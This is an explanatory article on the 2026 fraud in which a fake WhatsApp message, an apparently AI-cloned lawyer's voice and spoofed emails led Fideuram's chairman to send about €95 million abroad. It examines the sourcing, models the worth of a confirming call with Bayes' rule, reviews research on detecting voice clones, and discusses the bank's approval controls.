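# How a fake WhatsApp message and an AI-cloned voice took €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram

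## What happened at Fideuram, and who was involved?

In February 2026 fraudsters persuaded Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, to have about €95 million sent to accounts abroad, mostly in China and Hong Kong. They first sent a WhatsApp message asking for urgent transfers, posing as Carlo Messina, chief executive of Fideuram's parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. Then someone who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, a lawyer Molesini knew, phoned him. According to press accounts, the fraudsters had cloned Nastasi's voice with AI. Emails that seemed to come from Nastasi's firm supplied the account details, and Fideuram's finance director made the payments on Molesini's instruction. The bank soon noticed something was wrong and raised the alarm, and more than half of the money was recovered or frozen. About €36 million had gone into cryptocurrency and was still missing when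 the newspaper Corriere della Sera broke the story on 25 September 2026.

Neither Molesini nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation, according to two unnamed sources cited in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). The bank is not known to have taken any action against him, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Prosecutors in Milan have a suspect, a foreign national, but their inquiry was still open in late September. Without a trial verdict, the public account relies on journalists and their sources.

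### Fideuram and its parent

Fideuram is Italy's leading private bank and manages about €450 billion, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026). A private bank invests money for wealthy people and usually gives each client a personal adviser. Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank, controls Fideuram, so Reuters' headline attributes the loss to Intesa, although the money came from Fideuram.

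According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), the fraudsters' request, supposedly from Intesa's chief executive, looked plausible to Fideuram's chairman partly because both banks belong to the same group.

Fideuram manages €450 billion, which Il Post also cites as evidence that a request for nearly €100 million was well within the bank's reach. This is weak evidence, because the €450 billion is clients' wealth, and the fraudsters asked for transfers through the treasury, the department that manages and pays out the bank's own money. A better comparison would be with the payments the treasury normally makes, but neither Il Post nor Reuters gives their size. Il Post's other point, that sums of this order are normal in international deals of the kind the message described, is stronger.

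### The people

Molesini was Fideuram's chairman (in Italian, *presidente*), so he headed its board, whereas a chief executive runs a company from day to day. An agency photograph from October 2004 shows him presenting a new private bank, Intesa Private Banking. Its caption describes him as head of private banking at Banca Intesa, one of the two banks that later merged to form Intesa Sanpaolo. A picture caption in Forbes Italia's article gives him another title, chairman of Assoreti, the trade association for Italian firms that sell investments through networks of financial advisers.

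Messina, who runs Intesa Sanpaolo, had written nothing to Molesini. Someone else had used his name. As a chairman, Molesini did not work under another company's chief executive in the ordinary sense, but Messina led the group that controlled his bank. Forbes Italia describes the fraud as built around that chain of command.

Nastasi is the managing partner of A&O Shearman Italia, the Italian arm of a large international law firm. The fraudsters presented him as the go-between for the supposed deal. Molesini knew him personally and thought he recognised the voice. Il Giornale reports that the real Nastasi took no part in the fraud and knew nothing about it. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) also describes him as entirely uninvolved. Reuters does not name him, referring only to a senior partner at a prominent law firm.

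Il Giornale and Il Post both write that Fideuram's finance director, whom the press has not named, carried out the transfers at the chairman's request. Reuters writes only that Molesini instructed "his finance department".

The bank filed a criminal complaint through the lawyer Guido Alleva. The Milan prosecutors Alfonso Serritiello and Barbara Benzi took the case, coordinated by their colleague Eugenio Fusco, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026). Sonia Mancini, the judge who rules on prosecutors' requests during the investigation, signed the order that froze part of the money.

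### The kind of fraud it was

Il Post classes the case as a *CEO fraud*, in which someone poses as a senior executive to get an employee or colleague to send money. Italian companies have lost money to similar deceptions before. Il Giornale cites €5.5 million taken from the gaming company Sisal and €18 million lost by the engineering group Maire Tecnimont. The €95 million that left Fideuram was more than five times the larger of those sums. The target, the bank's chairman, was also unusually senior, since the typical victim is an employee who takes orders from the executive being impersonated.

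CEO fraud is a form of *social engineering*, which means deceiving people, rather than breaking into computers, to get into an organisation or take money from it. Il Giornale reports that the fraudsters did not need to break into any computer system because they could rely on the trust between senior people in the same group.

*Spoofing* means making a message, call or email appear to come from someone else. For example, a spoofed email may show a law firm's name and address even though nobody at the firm wrote it. The technique is much older than current AI.

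*Voice cloning* is the use of AI to produce speech that sounds like a particular real person. The software needs recordings of that person, and Il Post notes that public figures can be heard in plenty of interviews, conference talks and company videos. In 2025, according to Reuters, fraudsters used AI to mimic the voice of an Italian minister and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad, which the authorities later recovered. Il Giornale identifies the minister as Guido Crosetto, the defence minister, and reports that the caller said the money was needed to free two hostages in the Middle East, who did not exist. Fraudsters can fake faces too. Il Post compares the Fideuram case with one in Hong Kong in 2024, in which an employee was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction until a video conference with an AI-generated likeness of the company's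 finance chief persuaded them it was real. The company lost $25 million.

The detailed accounts of the Fideuram fraud mention AI only in connection with the voice on the telephone. They describe the WhatsApp message and the emails as fake, but faking those doesn't require AI.

### The dates

- **February 2026.** The fraudsters contact Molesini. Fideuram sends about €95 million abroad and raises the alarm shortly afterwards.
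- **12 March 2026.** Molesini resigns as chairman, citing personal reasons.
- **May 2026.** The Milan authorities carry out a preventive seizure, a court order that freezes assets while a criminal investigation is under way. It covers €13 million in a Portuguese bank.
- **25 September 2026.** Corriere della Sera publishes the story, and Reuters follows the same day with its own sources.
- **26 September 2026.** Il Giornale reports that Milan prosecutors are looking into two more bank frauds involving cloned voices.

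The February entry is the least precise. Reuters, Sky TG24 and il Giornale give the month but not the day. Forbes Italia writes that the whole €95 million went out within a few hours, but the others do not say how long the transfers took. The duration matters because payments made in one afternoon give the people processing them much less time to reconsider than payments spread over several days.

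The resignation came at most six weeks after the fraud. The public had no reason to connect the two, because Fideuram gave no further explanation for the departure and news of the theft did not come out until September. By then prosecutors had been investigating for months, and Sky TG24 reports that they had long since entered at least one name in their register of suspects.

### How the story became public

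Almost everything published about the case is based on two pieces of reporting. One is by the Milan daily Corriere della Sera, which ran the story in print and online on 25 September. Il Giornale retold it at 9:12 that morning and Sky TG24 at 9:51, and Forbes Italia and Il Post followed later in the day. All four credit Corriere. Il Post and il Giornale also put parts of the story in the conditional (Molesini *avrebbe ricevuto*, "is said to have received"), which Italian newspapers use to report claims without vouching for them.

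The retellings agree with one another, but this is weak evidence because they would repeat any mistake Corriere made. This applies to several of the more specific points, including Nastasi's name, the emails with the account details and the finance director's role, none of which is in the Reuters article.

Reuters' report is the other one. It credits Corriere with having the story first, then tells it again on the word of two people "familiar with the matter". Those two confirmed the main points:

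- the €95 million, and the €36 million still missing
- the WhatsApp message in Messina's name
- the follow-up call in a lawyer's voice replicated with AI
- the transfers, mainly to China and Hong Kong

They also said no Fideuram executive was under investigation. One of the two added that Milan prosecutors suspect a foreign national living outside Europe of computer fraud.

The Reuters report supports Corriere's account, since Reuters spoke to sources itself. It is hard to judge how independent that support is, because Reuters does not say whether its sources work for the bank, the prosecutors or someone else, and the same people may have spoken to both newsrooms. Intesa Sanpaolo and Fideuram could have settled many of the details, but both declined to comment.

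Il Giornale's follow-up of 26 September again credits Corriere for the Fideuram story, but it adds details about the suspect and describes the two other inquiries, without saying where that information comes from. In one inquiry, a manager at another bank is said to have authorised about €24 million of payments in May. The other concerns a smaller institution and about €2 million. Prosecutors had found no link between the three cases at that point, so the two newer ones are evidence that similar frauds were going on but don't help identify who robbed Fideuram.

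Some later accounts go beyond the reports they draw on. TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message*, published on 28 September, relays Reuters but adds a claim that Reuters does not report, that no humans were behind the phone call. Reuters' sources said callers used AI to replicate the lawyer's voice, so a person may have been speaking through a cloned voice. TechSpot also describes Molesini as an executive who lost his position because of an AI scam, whereas Reuters reports only that he resigned in March for what he called personal reasons.

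## How did the message, the call and the emails persuade the chairman?

Each contact settled a doubt that Molesini could reasonably have had. He learned from the WhatsApp message who wanted the money and why it had to come from Fideuram. The phone call made the request look genuine, because a lawyer he knew seemed to be working on the same deal. The emails gave him the companies and accounts to pay. The message, the call and the emails all came from the same fraudsters, so their consistency was not evidence that the deal existed.

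La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* dates the loss to between Monday 23 and Wednesday 25 February. The message may have arrived earlier, but if it came that week, Molesini had at most three working days between hearing of the deal and the last transfer. Forbes Italia's claim that the money went out within a few hours is compatible with those dates.

### The WhatsApp message

The message, written as if from Messina, was about a financial deal abroad that Intesa wanted and was about to miss. To save the deal, Fideuram had to make several urgent transfers from its own treasury, because something supposedly prevented Intesa from paying directly. Il Post and il Giornale both call the obstacle technical, while Avico (2026), in *Truffa da 36 milioni all’ex presidente di Fideuram*, calls it practical. The difference probably means nothing, since all three were paraphrasing Corriere della Sera.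 None of them explains what the obstacle was supposed to be.

The supposed obstacle explained why Intesa needed a subsidiary's money, when a bank of its size would normally pay for its own deals. It may also have excused the informal channel. A chief executive who asks for nearly €100 million over a messaging app would usually look strange, but less so if he is dealing with an emergency and the normal route is blocked.

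Molesini also didn't have to judge whether the deal was a good one. According to Reuters, the false Messina wanted urgent help with an Intesa transaction. If the head of the group had already decided to go ahead, Molesini only had to help with the payment. Messina's position gave him reason to defer to that decision.

The deadline discouraged Molesini from checking, because if the deal was real, a delay could lose it and he would be responsible. He would consider the possibility that the deal didn't exist only if he already doubted the message.

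Nor did the amount give the fraud away, since it was unremarkable for an international deal and Fideuram had the money to pay it.

Molesini can't have spoken to the real Messina before the money left, because one conversation would have exposed the fraud. If the fraudsters asked for secrecy, that would help explain why he didn't. The first message in the Hong Kong fraud of 2024 concerned a confidential transaction, but the accounts of the Fideuram case mention no request for secrecy.

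### The call in the lawyer's voice

After reading the message, Molesini could still have doubted that Messina wrote it. The call dealt with that doubt, because someone who sounded like Nastasi presented himself as the intermediary for the deal described in the message. In Reuters' slightly different version, the caller confirmed the instruction, which would have had much the same effect on Molesini.

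A lawyer suited the part because large cross-border deals usually involve outside lawyers. Nastasi's firm, whose revenue Il Post puts at €3.7 billion, is big enough to handle one. A lawyer who worked for neither bank and already knew about the deal seemed to confirm it independently, which a second message from the false Messina could not have done. The fraudsters had invented the deal, but Molesini could reasonably have assumed that anyone who knew about it was involved in it.

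Molesini also thought he recognised the caller's voice, because the fraudsters had reportedly used AI to copy one he knew. On nearly every phone call, people compare the voice they hear with the one they remember, without deciding to, and this check is usually reliable. Molesini had therefore not taken the caller's identity purely on trust.

If the chairman had not recognised the voice, he would have had only the caller's name and knowledge of the deal to go on, and he might have wanted to ring the firm to check. Nobody has explained whether the fraudsters knew that he and Nastasi were acquainted or, if they did, how they found out. Nastasi is a prominent business lawyer in Italy, so they may have guessed that a senior banker would know him.

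### The emails with the account details

Emails that seemed to come from Nastasi's firm contained the names of the companies and the details of the foreign accounts to which the money should be sent. Il Giornale writes that the fraudsters had made the emails look in every respect like the firm's own.

On their own, emails from a law firm asking a bank to pay tens of millions of euros to companies abroad would have been suspicious. But the intermediary had already introduced himself by phone, so paperwork from his office was the obvious next step. The emails also made the call more believable, because written details from the firm supported the caller's claim to belong to it.

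Because the false Messina had described a deal abroad, Molesini also expected the payees to be foreign. Without that pretext, transfers this large to unfamiliar companies in China and Hong Kong might have worried him.

There is less evidence for the emails than for the message and the call, because Reuters' sources do not mention them. Il Giornale's follow-up of 26 September lists fake emails among the methods used in the Milan bank frauds but does not describe the ones Molesini received.

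According to *Des escrocs ont utilisé un deepfake vocal généré par IA*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, the fraudsters supported their request with 11 forged documents. This claim is unconfirmed. Neither Reuters nor the Italian accounts cited here mention such documents, and the origin of the figure is unclear. The documents could have been attachments to the emails, or the number could be an error. If they existed, they would have looked to Molesini and the finance director like the file on a real transaction.

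### Whose voice was cloned

In most accounts, the fraudsters impersonated Messina in writing and Nastasi by voice, but some reports are less clear. Reuters' opening sentence says that fraudsters used AI to impersonate "senior executives", but its sources mention AI only in connection with the lawyer's voice. On the Bangladeshi site bdnews24, the subheading above Reuters' story could mean that the fraudsters cloned both men's voices. Forbes Italia describes the supposed call from Nastasi as a "second" phone call, but the only earlier contact it mentions is the WhatsApp message.

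The daily Il Fatto Quotidiano contradicts the usual version. In its story, which the news aggregator Zazoom relays under the headline *Una telefonata dall’ad di Intesa* (2026), the fraud begins with an AI-generated voice on a WhatsApp call. According to the headline, Intesa's chief executive ordered the transfers by telephone. A summary of the same story, which appears alongside Zazoom's *Indagato un israeliano per la truffa all’ex presidente di banca Fideuram* (2026), states explicitly that a cloned voice impersonated the chief executive.

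This version deserves some weight. Il Fatto refers to a five-page court document that describes the whole affair, so its reporters may have had a source that the outlets retelling Corriere's story did not.

There are stronger reasons to doubt that the fraudsters cloned Messina's voice. Corriere della Sera and Reuters' two sources all describe a written message from the false Messina and a call in the lawyer's voice. A clone of the voice of Italy's most powerful banker would have been the most striking part of the story, so they are unlikely to have all left it out. A journalist summarising a WhatsApp message from "Messina" and a phone call with a cloned voice could have mistakenly combined the two into a WhatsApp call from Messina.

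Both versions could also be partly right. The fraudsters may have made the lawyer's call over WhatsApp, or they may have called in Messina's voice as well as sending the message. If Molesini heard what sounded like Messina giving the order, the lawyer's call was only extra reassurance. If he had only text from Messina's impersonator, the lawyer's was the only familiar voice he heard. The second account is more likely on the published evidence, but the wording of the court document would settle the question.

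### How much a confirming call is worth

A call that confirms a message is weaker evidence the more easily a fraudster could have made the same call, even though it feels like strong evidence. The following example shows this with invented numbers, which are not estimates of what Molesini thought.

Suppose a bank chairman reads an urgent request and puts the odds of fraud at 1 to 4. That means one chance of fraud for every four chances that the deal is real, or a 20% probability of fraud. A lawyer he knows then rings to confirm the deal. If the deal is real, such a call is likely, so give it a probability of 0.9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

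odds of fraud after the call = odds before the call × (probability of the call if it is a fraud ÷ probability of the call if the deal is real)

If fraudsters could fake such a call only 1% of the time, the odds of fraud are 1/4 × 0.01/0.9, or 1 to 360, so the chairman can be almost certain that the deal is real. If they could fake it 80% of the time, the odds are 1/4 × 0.8/0.9, or 1 to 4.5, which is hardly better than the 1 to 4 before the call.

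The last column of this table gives the average loss on a €95 million payment at each probability, assuming the bank recovers nothing.

| How often fraudsters could fake the call | Odds of fraud after the call | Probability of fraud | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 360 | 0.3% | €0.3 million |
| 10% | 1 to 36 | 2.7% | €2.6 million |
| 50% | 1 to 7.2 | 12% | €11.6 million |
| 80% | 1 to 4.5 | 18% | €17.3 million |
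| 90% | 1 to 4 | 20% | €19 million |

In the bottom row the call is worth nothing, because it is exactly as likely in a fraud as in a real deal.

The chairman in the example has to guess how easy it is to fake a familiar voice, and most of his life's experience would put his guess near the top of the table. Imitating a particular person well enough to fool an acquaintance used to take a rare talent, but Il Post now describes voice cloning as not very difficult. If he still assumes 1% when the true figure is 80%, he will reason correctly but put the odds of fraud at 1 to 360 instead of 1 to 4.5.

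The emails make the mistake worse. Suppose the chairman also believes that fraudsters could fake the law firm's emails only 1% of the time, and that a real deal would produce such emails 90% of the time. If he treats the emails as separate evidence, he multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.01/0.9 again, which brings them to 1 to 32,400 and leaves him with practically no doubt.

But a fraudster who has got this far is almost certain to send account details, because he cannot collect any money without them. If he can also imitate the firm's emails reliably, the probability that a fraud would include such emails is close to 1. If the odds start at the more realistic 1 to 4.5, the emails move them to about 1 to 4. That is about where they stood after the first message, even though the chairman has since received a phone call and written instructions that agree with it in every detail.

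A second channel is therefore evidence only if the person who sent the first message does not control it. Who chose the channel matters more than whether it is a call, an email or a video conference. Molesini received the message, the call and the emails, and in the published accounts he initiated none of them.

A *call-back* avoids this problem. The person who receives a request contacts the supposed sender on a number or channel he already knows to be theirs. If the chairman in the example rings Intesa's chief executive on a number he has used for years, the fraudsters would have to control that line as well. Suppose they could manage this once in a thousand attempts, and that in a real deal the chief executive would answer and confirm with probability 0.9. A confirmation then reduces the odds of fraud from the original 1 to 4 down to 1 to 3,600. If the deal is a fraud, the chief executive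 will most likely have never heard of it. Ringing a number given in the suspicious message or emails would be a weaker check, because the fraudsters may have chosen who answers.

### What nobody has published

Public reports do not explain how the WhatsApp message was made to look like Messina's. Some headlines listed by Zazoom mention a fake Messina number and others a fake WhatsApp account, without details. The method affects how easily Molesini could have spotted the deception. Comparing the sender's number with the one in his contacts might have been enough if the number was unfamiliar, but it would have reassured him if the message appeared to come from Messina's usual number.

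The exact wording is also unpublished, and journalists' paraphrases describe only an urgent request and a vague obstacle. The number of messages is unclear too, because Il Post mentions WhatsApp "messages" in its introduction but describes just one in its detailed account. If Molesini asked questions and the false Messina answered them, the exchange would have been more persuasive than a single message, but it would also have given Molesini more chances to notice something wrong.

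Less is known about the call than about the message or the emails. The accounts don't give its length, what was said beyond the confirmation, or whether Molesini questioned the caller. A convincing voice would have been nearly enough to confirm the deal in thirty seconds, but to discuss it with an experienced banker for fifteen minutes, the caller would also have had to sound like a lawyer who knew the transaction.

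## How do we know the voice was made with AI?

The public evidence for AI is indirect. Nobody appears to have published a recording of the call, a forensic analysis of the voice or a court document explaining how the fraudsters produced it. Several news outlets report that the voice was a clone, but none explains how anyone found out. AI is still the most likely explanation, because the caller sounded like a man who by all accounts did not make the call, and software makes that kind of imitation easy.

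### The evidence so far

The Italian accounts take the AI claim, like most of the story, from Corriere della Sera. Il Giornale writes that the use of AI was discovered later, without saying who discovered it or how. The finding may have come from a laboratory analysis, or someone may have simply deduced that the voice was fake because Nastasi said he had never called.

The best available evidence is that Reuters' two sources said the callers used AI. This evidence is weaker because Reuters did not say whether the sources knew of a technical finding or were repeating what the bank and the investigators assumed.

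Molesini reportedly recognised the voice as Nastasi's, and Nastasi reportedly had nothing to do with the call. If both are true, either someone imitated Nastasi or Molesini mistook another voice for his, but neither fact is evidence of AI in particular. Il Giornale's follow-up describes the voice as perfectly reproduced, yet Molesini is the only person known to have heard it, and people can easily remember a voice that fooled them as more convincing than it was. The accounts also don't say how investigators established that Nastasi was uninvolved.

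The court documents probably don't settle whether the voice was made with AI. Sky TG24 mentions only the seizure order from May, which names a foreign suspect, though the name may be fictitious. To freeze money in a Portuguese account, a judge has to connect the account with the fraud, and whether the caller used software or imitated the voice without it makes little difference to that. The five-page document that Il Fatto Quotidiano refers to may include more about the voice, but its text is not public.

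### How voice cloning works

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) outlines the two steps of voice cloning. First, a neural network analyses recordings of a person and captures the distinctive features of their voice, such as tone, accent, rhythm and breathing patterns. A second network then uses those features to generate new speech instead of rearranging the old recordings, so the cloned voice can say sentences the person has never spoken.

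The software can read typed text aloud in the cloned voice. It can also convert another person's normal speech into that voice, keeping the words and usually much of the speaker's timing.

The reports don't say which method the fraudsters used. They may have talked through a cloned voice, typed their replies or played sentences prepared in advance.

It is also possible that the call was fully automated, as TechSpot described it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which AI agents held scam conversations by phone and got sensitive information from people. But fraudsters who had prepared a false deal, forged emails and foreign accounts would have had good reason to have a person conduct the call, since one odd answer from an AI could have ruined the fraud.

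The method would matter to investigators. If a person spoke through the clone, the gang probably had at least one member who spoke fluent Italian and could sound like a business lawyer. Converted speech may also contain traces of the original speaker. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) discusses *source speaker tracing*, the attempt to identify that speaker.

### Can listeners tell a clone from the real person?

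A voice clone can fail by sounding artificial, or by sounding human but not like the right person. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested these separately, using clones of 220 people's voices.

In the identity experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. The typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs in which two real people had similar voices, so listeners weren't answering "same person" to everything.

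Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Guessing would have given 50%. Molesini's situation was more like the first group's because, as far as anyone has reported, he had no warning that the voice might be artificial.

Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, found less impressive results for clones in a larger experiment with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners thought a clone and a real recording of the same speaker were the same person in 59% of responses. With two real recordings of the speaker, the figure was 69%, only ten percentage points higher. Listeners also thought two different real speakers were the same person in 26% of responses.

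People do somewhat better when they know they are looking for fakes. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game with speech from 138 AI systems. The players detected 71.2% of the fakes overall, but only 61.3% of those from commercial systems. They accepted 64.1% of real recordings as real, down from 72.7% in a similar study in 2021. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all speech without getting better at spotting fakes.

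By these numbers, a careful listener would accept 38.7% of commercial fakes and 64.1% of real voices as real, so his judgment that a voice sounds real is only weak evidence that it is. Suppose the chance that a voice is fake is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. After he decides that it sounds real, the odds are 1/4 × 0.387/0.641, or about 1 to 6.6, which is still a 13% chance of a fake.

Smaller studies have found even worse performance. Bhatti and colleagues played 16 short scam calls to 22 people, who classified only 37.5% correctly. Most participants took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The AI voices were generic, so the study doesn't show whether a clone can pass for a particular person. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people who were asked to mark the artificial parts of recordings detected fully synthetic speech at a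 rate below chance. The exact figures might differ in larger studies, but both results fit the conclusion of *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) that people cannot reliably detect AI voices unaided.

### What if the listener knows the voice?

Most of these listeners were judging strangers' voices. Even in Tang and Groh's study, which used public figures, listeners did not correctly name the first speaker in 78% of trials. Molesini knew Nastasi personally, which could have made him much harder to fool. According to research that Tang and Groh review, people recognise familiar voices from long-term memory, but they match unfamiliar voices by comparing acoustic features, which leads to more mistakes.

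The experiments on familiar voices disagree:

- López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, tested 28 Spanish listeners. With Spanish celebrities, their accuracy was 76.7% for voices they knew and 73.9% for voices they didn't, which was not a significant difference. They also cite an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy was about 80% for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones.
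- Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, describe an experiment with a clone of a university professor whom the participants knew. They recognised it as a clone in only 37% of cases.
- *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* reports on 47 people who rated recordings and clones of their own and a friend's voice. They found the clones less trustworthy than the recordings, or about equally so, while 47 people who didn't know the speakers tended to prefer the clones.

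The last result suggests that friends notice imperfections that strangers miss. But a listener who finds a friend's voice slightly less trustworthy won't necessarily conclude that a machine produced it. On an ordinary call, they could attribute the difference to a cold, tiredness or a bad connection.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to what reportedly happened to Molesini. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends and staged scam calls using a clone of a voice the recipient knew. The calls appeared to come from the real speaker's number. They were highly persuasive, but the study was small and relied on participants' own accounts, and the trusted number may have persuaded them as much as the voice did. Nobody has reported what number appeared on Molesini's phone.

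### From the laboratory to a call from an acquaintance

Molesini would have been easier to fool than the participants in most of these studies. He wasn't taking part in a test, so he had no reason to listen for signs that the voice was fake. He was probably thinking more about the deal than about how the lawyer sounded. Phone connections can also remove detail from speech, including some of the faults that might reveal a clone.

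Barrington and colleagues expect people to be worse at spotting clones in real life because they pay less attention to the voice. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it yet. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 listeners a simple memory task to do at the same time, and it didn't generally make them worse at spotting clones. In a second experiment, listeners who watched related news footage did better. A chairman dealing with an urgent €95 million request would have had much more on his mind than either group.

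Other differences would have helped Molesini, because a real conversation can last much longer than a clip of a few seconds and the listener can ask questions. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, and suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, they measured a median accuracy of 76.7% for unscripted clips and 56.7% for scripted ones, but couldn't clearly separate the effect of spontaneity from that of length. If the call was short and the false Nastasi did most of the talking, Molesini would have lost most of this advantage.

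Most of the experiments used English, and none of those described here tested Italian. Language can matter. In López-Jareño and colleagues' study, Spanish listeners were right about 65.8% of the Spanish clips but only 55.2% of the Japanese ones. Molesini was presumably listening to his own language, so he should have been better than a foreigner at noticing a strange accent or phrase. But fraudsters can discard a bad clone, whereas most experiments include the unconvincing clones in their averages.

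We therefore can't turn the 80% from Barrington's identity experiment into a probability that a clone would have fooled Molesini, but the experiments show that his mistake would have been a common one.

### Could it have been something other than AI?

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* recommends that anyone interpreting voice evidence consider synthetic speech as well as two older explanations, that the person really spoke or that someone with a similar voice did. In the Fideuram case, Nastasi was reportedly not involved, which rules out the possibility that he made the call. The remaining possibilities are a clone, a human mimic, a caller with a roughly similar voice, or edited recordings of Nastasi.

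A mimic could have made the call without any software. Impressionists usually imitate famous people, though, and Nastasi is well known mainly in Italian business circles. The gang would have needed someone who could learn his voice from a few talks or interviews and then discuss a financial deal while imitating it. We can learn little from the listening experiments about how often this would work, because the speakers weren't trying to sound like each other. Listeners confused two real speakers in 11% and 26% of cases, and a practised mimic would presumably fool them more often.

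Edited recordings are less likely. To assemble a call from Nastasi's real words, the fraudsters would have needed clips of him saying everything the conversation required, including words that fitted an invented deal. They could have managed a sentence or two, but they would have struggled to answer an unexpected question. Mixing real and synthetic speech would have been more practical, though it would still count as using AI. Such mixtures are very hard to notice. Gohsen and colleagues cite a study in which people identified them correctly only 16% of the time.

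The most serious alternative is an ordinary caller with no special skill. Molesini already believed in the deal, so a man of about the right age and accent who introduced himself as Nastasi might have been enough, especially on a poor line. Expectation can influence what people think they hear. CREST's *Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime* suggests, from work on cloned celebrity voices, that past experience of a speaker may make it harder to judge the voice objectively. Erscoi and Kinnunen found that varying the instructions, the emotional priming and the labels on the recordings had no overall effect on detection, but those are weaker cues than a message from the head of one's banking group.

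The stronger argument against this explanation is that voice cloning is cheap. A gang that had gone to the trouble of imitating a law firm's emails had little reason to rely on a rough imitation of the voice when it could copy it. A weaker argument is that a rough imitation would have been too risky for a €95 million fraud. Fraudsters can try many targets, and the public is more likely to hear about the attempts that succeed.

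The following evidence would help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| AI clone | Traces of synthesis in a recording of the call; cloning software or generated audio on a suspect's computer; a suspect's payments to a cloning service |
| Human mimic | A recording with no sign of synthesis, in which the caller imitates Nastasi's way of speaking; an accomplice's testimony |
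| Edited recordings | Phrases identical to ones in Nastasi's public talks; abrupt changes in background sound |
| Similar voice and an expectant listener | A recording in which people who know Nastasi don't recognise him when they hear it without being given a name |

Much of this evidence requires a recording, and most people don't record their phone calls. If Molesini didn't, investigators would have to rely on what they find in suspects' devices and accounts, or on what a suspect tells them.

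Even with a recording, software for detecting AI speech would not give a certain answer. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time overall, far more often than their human listeners, but its accuracy fell to about 84% on speech from two types of AI system. They warn that such detectors often fail on speech from unfamiliar systems. Comparing the voice with genuine recordings of Nastasi would help even less in identifying a clone, because a good clone would also match them closely.

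## Which approvals let the money leave the bank?

According to the September reports, Molesini passed the order to pay to Fideuram's finance director, who had the transfers made from the bank's own treasury. The reports don't mention anyone else approving the payments.

This account is incomplete, because Italian banking rules keep a bank's chairman out of day-to-day management, and sending €95 million abroad is a management decision. Either someone with executive powers approved the transfers, perhaps the finance director, or Fideuram made them on the instructions of a man who had no authority to order them.

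### From the chairman to the treasury

The fullest accounts describe Molesini's role differently. Reuters says he "instructed" his finance department, while Il Post says he asked the finance director to start the transfers. Il Giornale says the finance director acted *su indicazione del presidente*, and *indicazione* can mean anything from a suggestion to an instruction. The finance director was mostly obeying if Molesini gave an order, but made the decision if it was a request. All three accounts are paraphrases, so their wording is weak evidence either way.

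The money seems to have been the bank's own, since it came from the treasury and the reports contain no sign that the fraudsters touched a client's account. This may have made the payments harder to notice, because only the bank's staff watch the treasury's accounts and no client would see his balance fall and complain.

Fideuram's half-year report also suggests that the bank bore the loss. It recorded €38 million of charges unrelated to ordinary operations in the six months to 30 June 2026, compared with zero a year earlier, according to an extract from the newspaper La Verità in Zazoom's *Truffato l'ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026). La Verità treats the charges as a sign of the fraud. This is plausible because the amount is close to the €36 million still missing, but the words it quotes from the half-year report mention only growing operational risks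 from fraud in general. Operational risk covers losses from failed procedures, human error, faulty systems or outside events, so the term does not show whether the bank's own controls were to blame.

Nobody has reported a break-in to Fideuram's computer systems. Passwords, security codes and access rights check whether the person using the system is who he claims to be. They would not have stopped these payments, because real employees gave the instructions.

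A Reuters source said that prosecutors suspect a foreign national of computer fraud, which Italian law treats as a separate offence from ordinary fraud and which involves interfering with a computer system or its data. Reuters doesn't explain what the alleged interference was. That suspicion alone doesn't establish that someone broke into the bank, but it is a reason not to treat the absence of a break-in as proven.

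### What the September reports leave out

An auditor trying to reconstruct the approvals would need several facts that the reports do not give:

- how many transfers Fideuram made, and how large each one was
- whether anyone had to approve them besides the finance director, and who did
- what limits applied to the finance director, to the treasury and to payments to new payees
- whether anyone at Fideuram tried to reach Messina or his office before the money left
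- whether Fideuram's chief executive knew about the transfers

The number of transfers matters because many controls depend on the size of each payment. Reuters reports a series of transfers, and Sky TG24 reports several. If a bank sent every payment above €5 million to a senior committee, for example, the committee would see five transfers of €19 million each but not fifty of €1.9 million each.

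The chief executive's part is equally unclear, because the reports of the fraud do not mention a chief executive of Fideuram. Lino Mainolfi held the post in August 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Fideuram*, a news agency story about the bank's inflows of client money, but that doesn't show who held it in February.

None of this is evidence that the approvals were missing. The journalists were writing about a cloned voice and the theft of €95 million, and may have left out a routine countersignature even if they knew of one.

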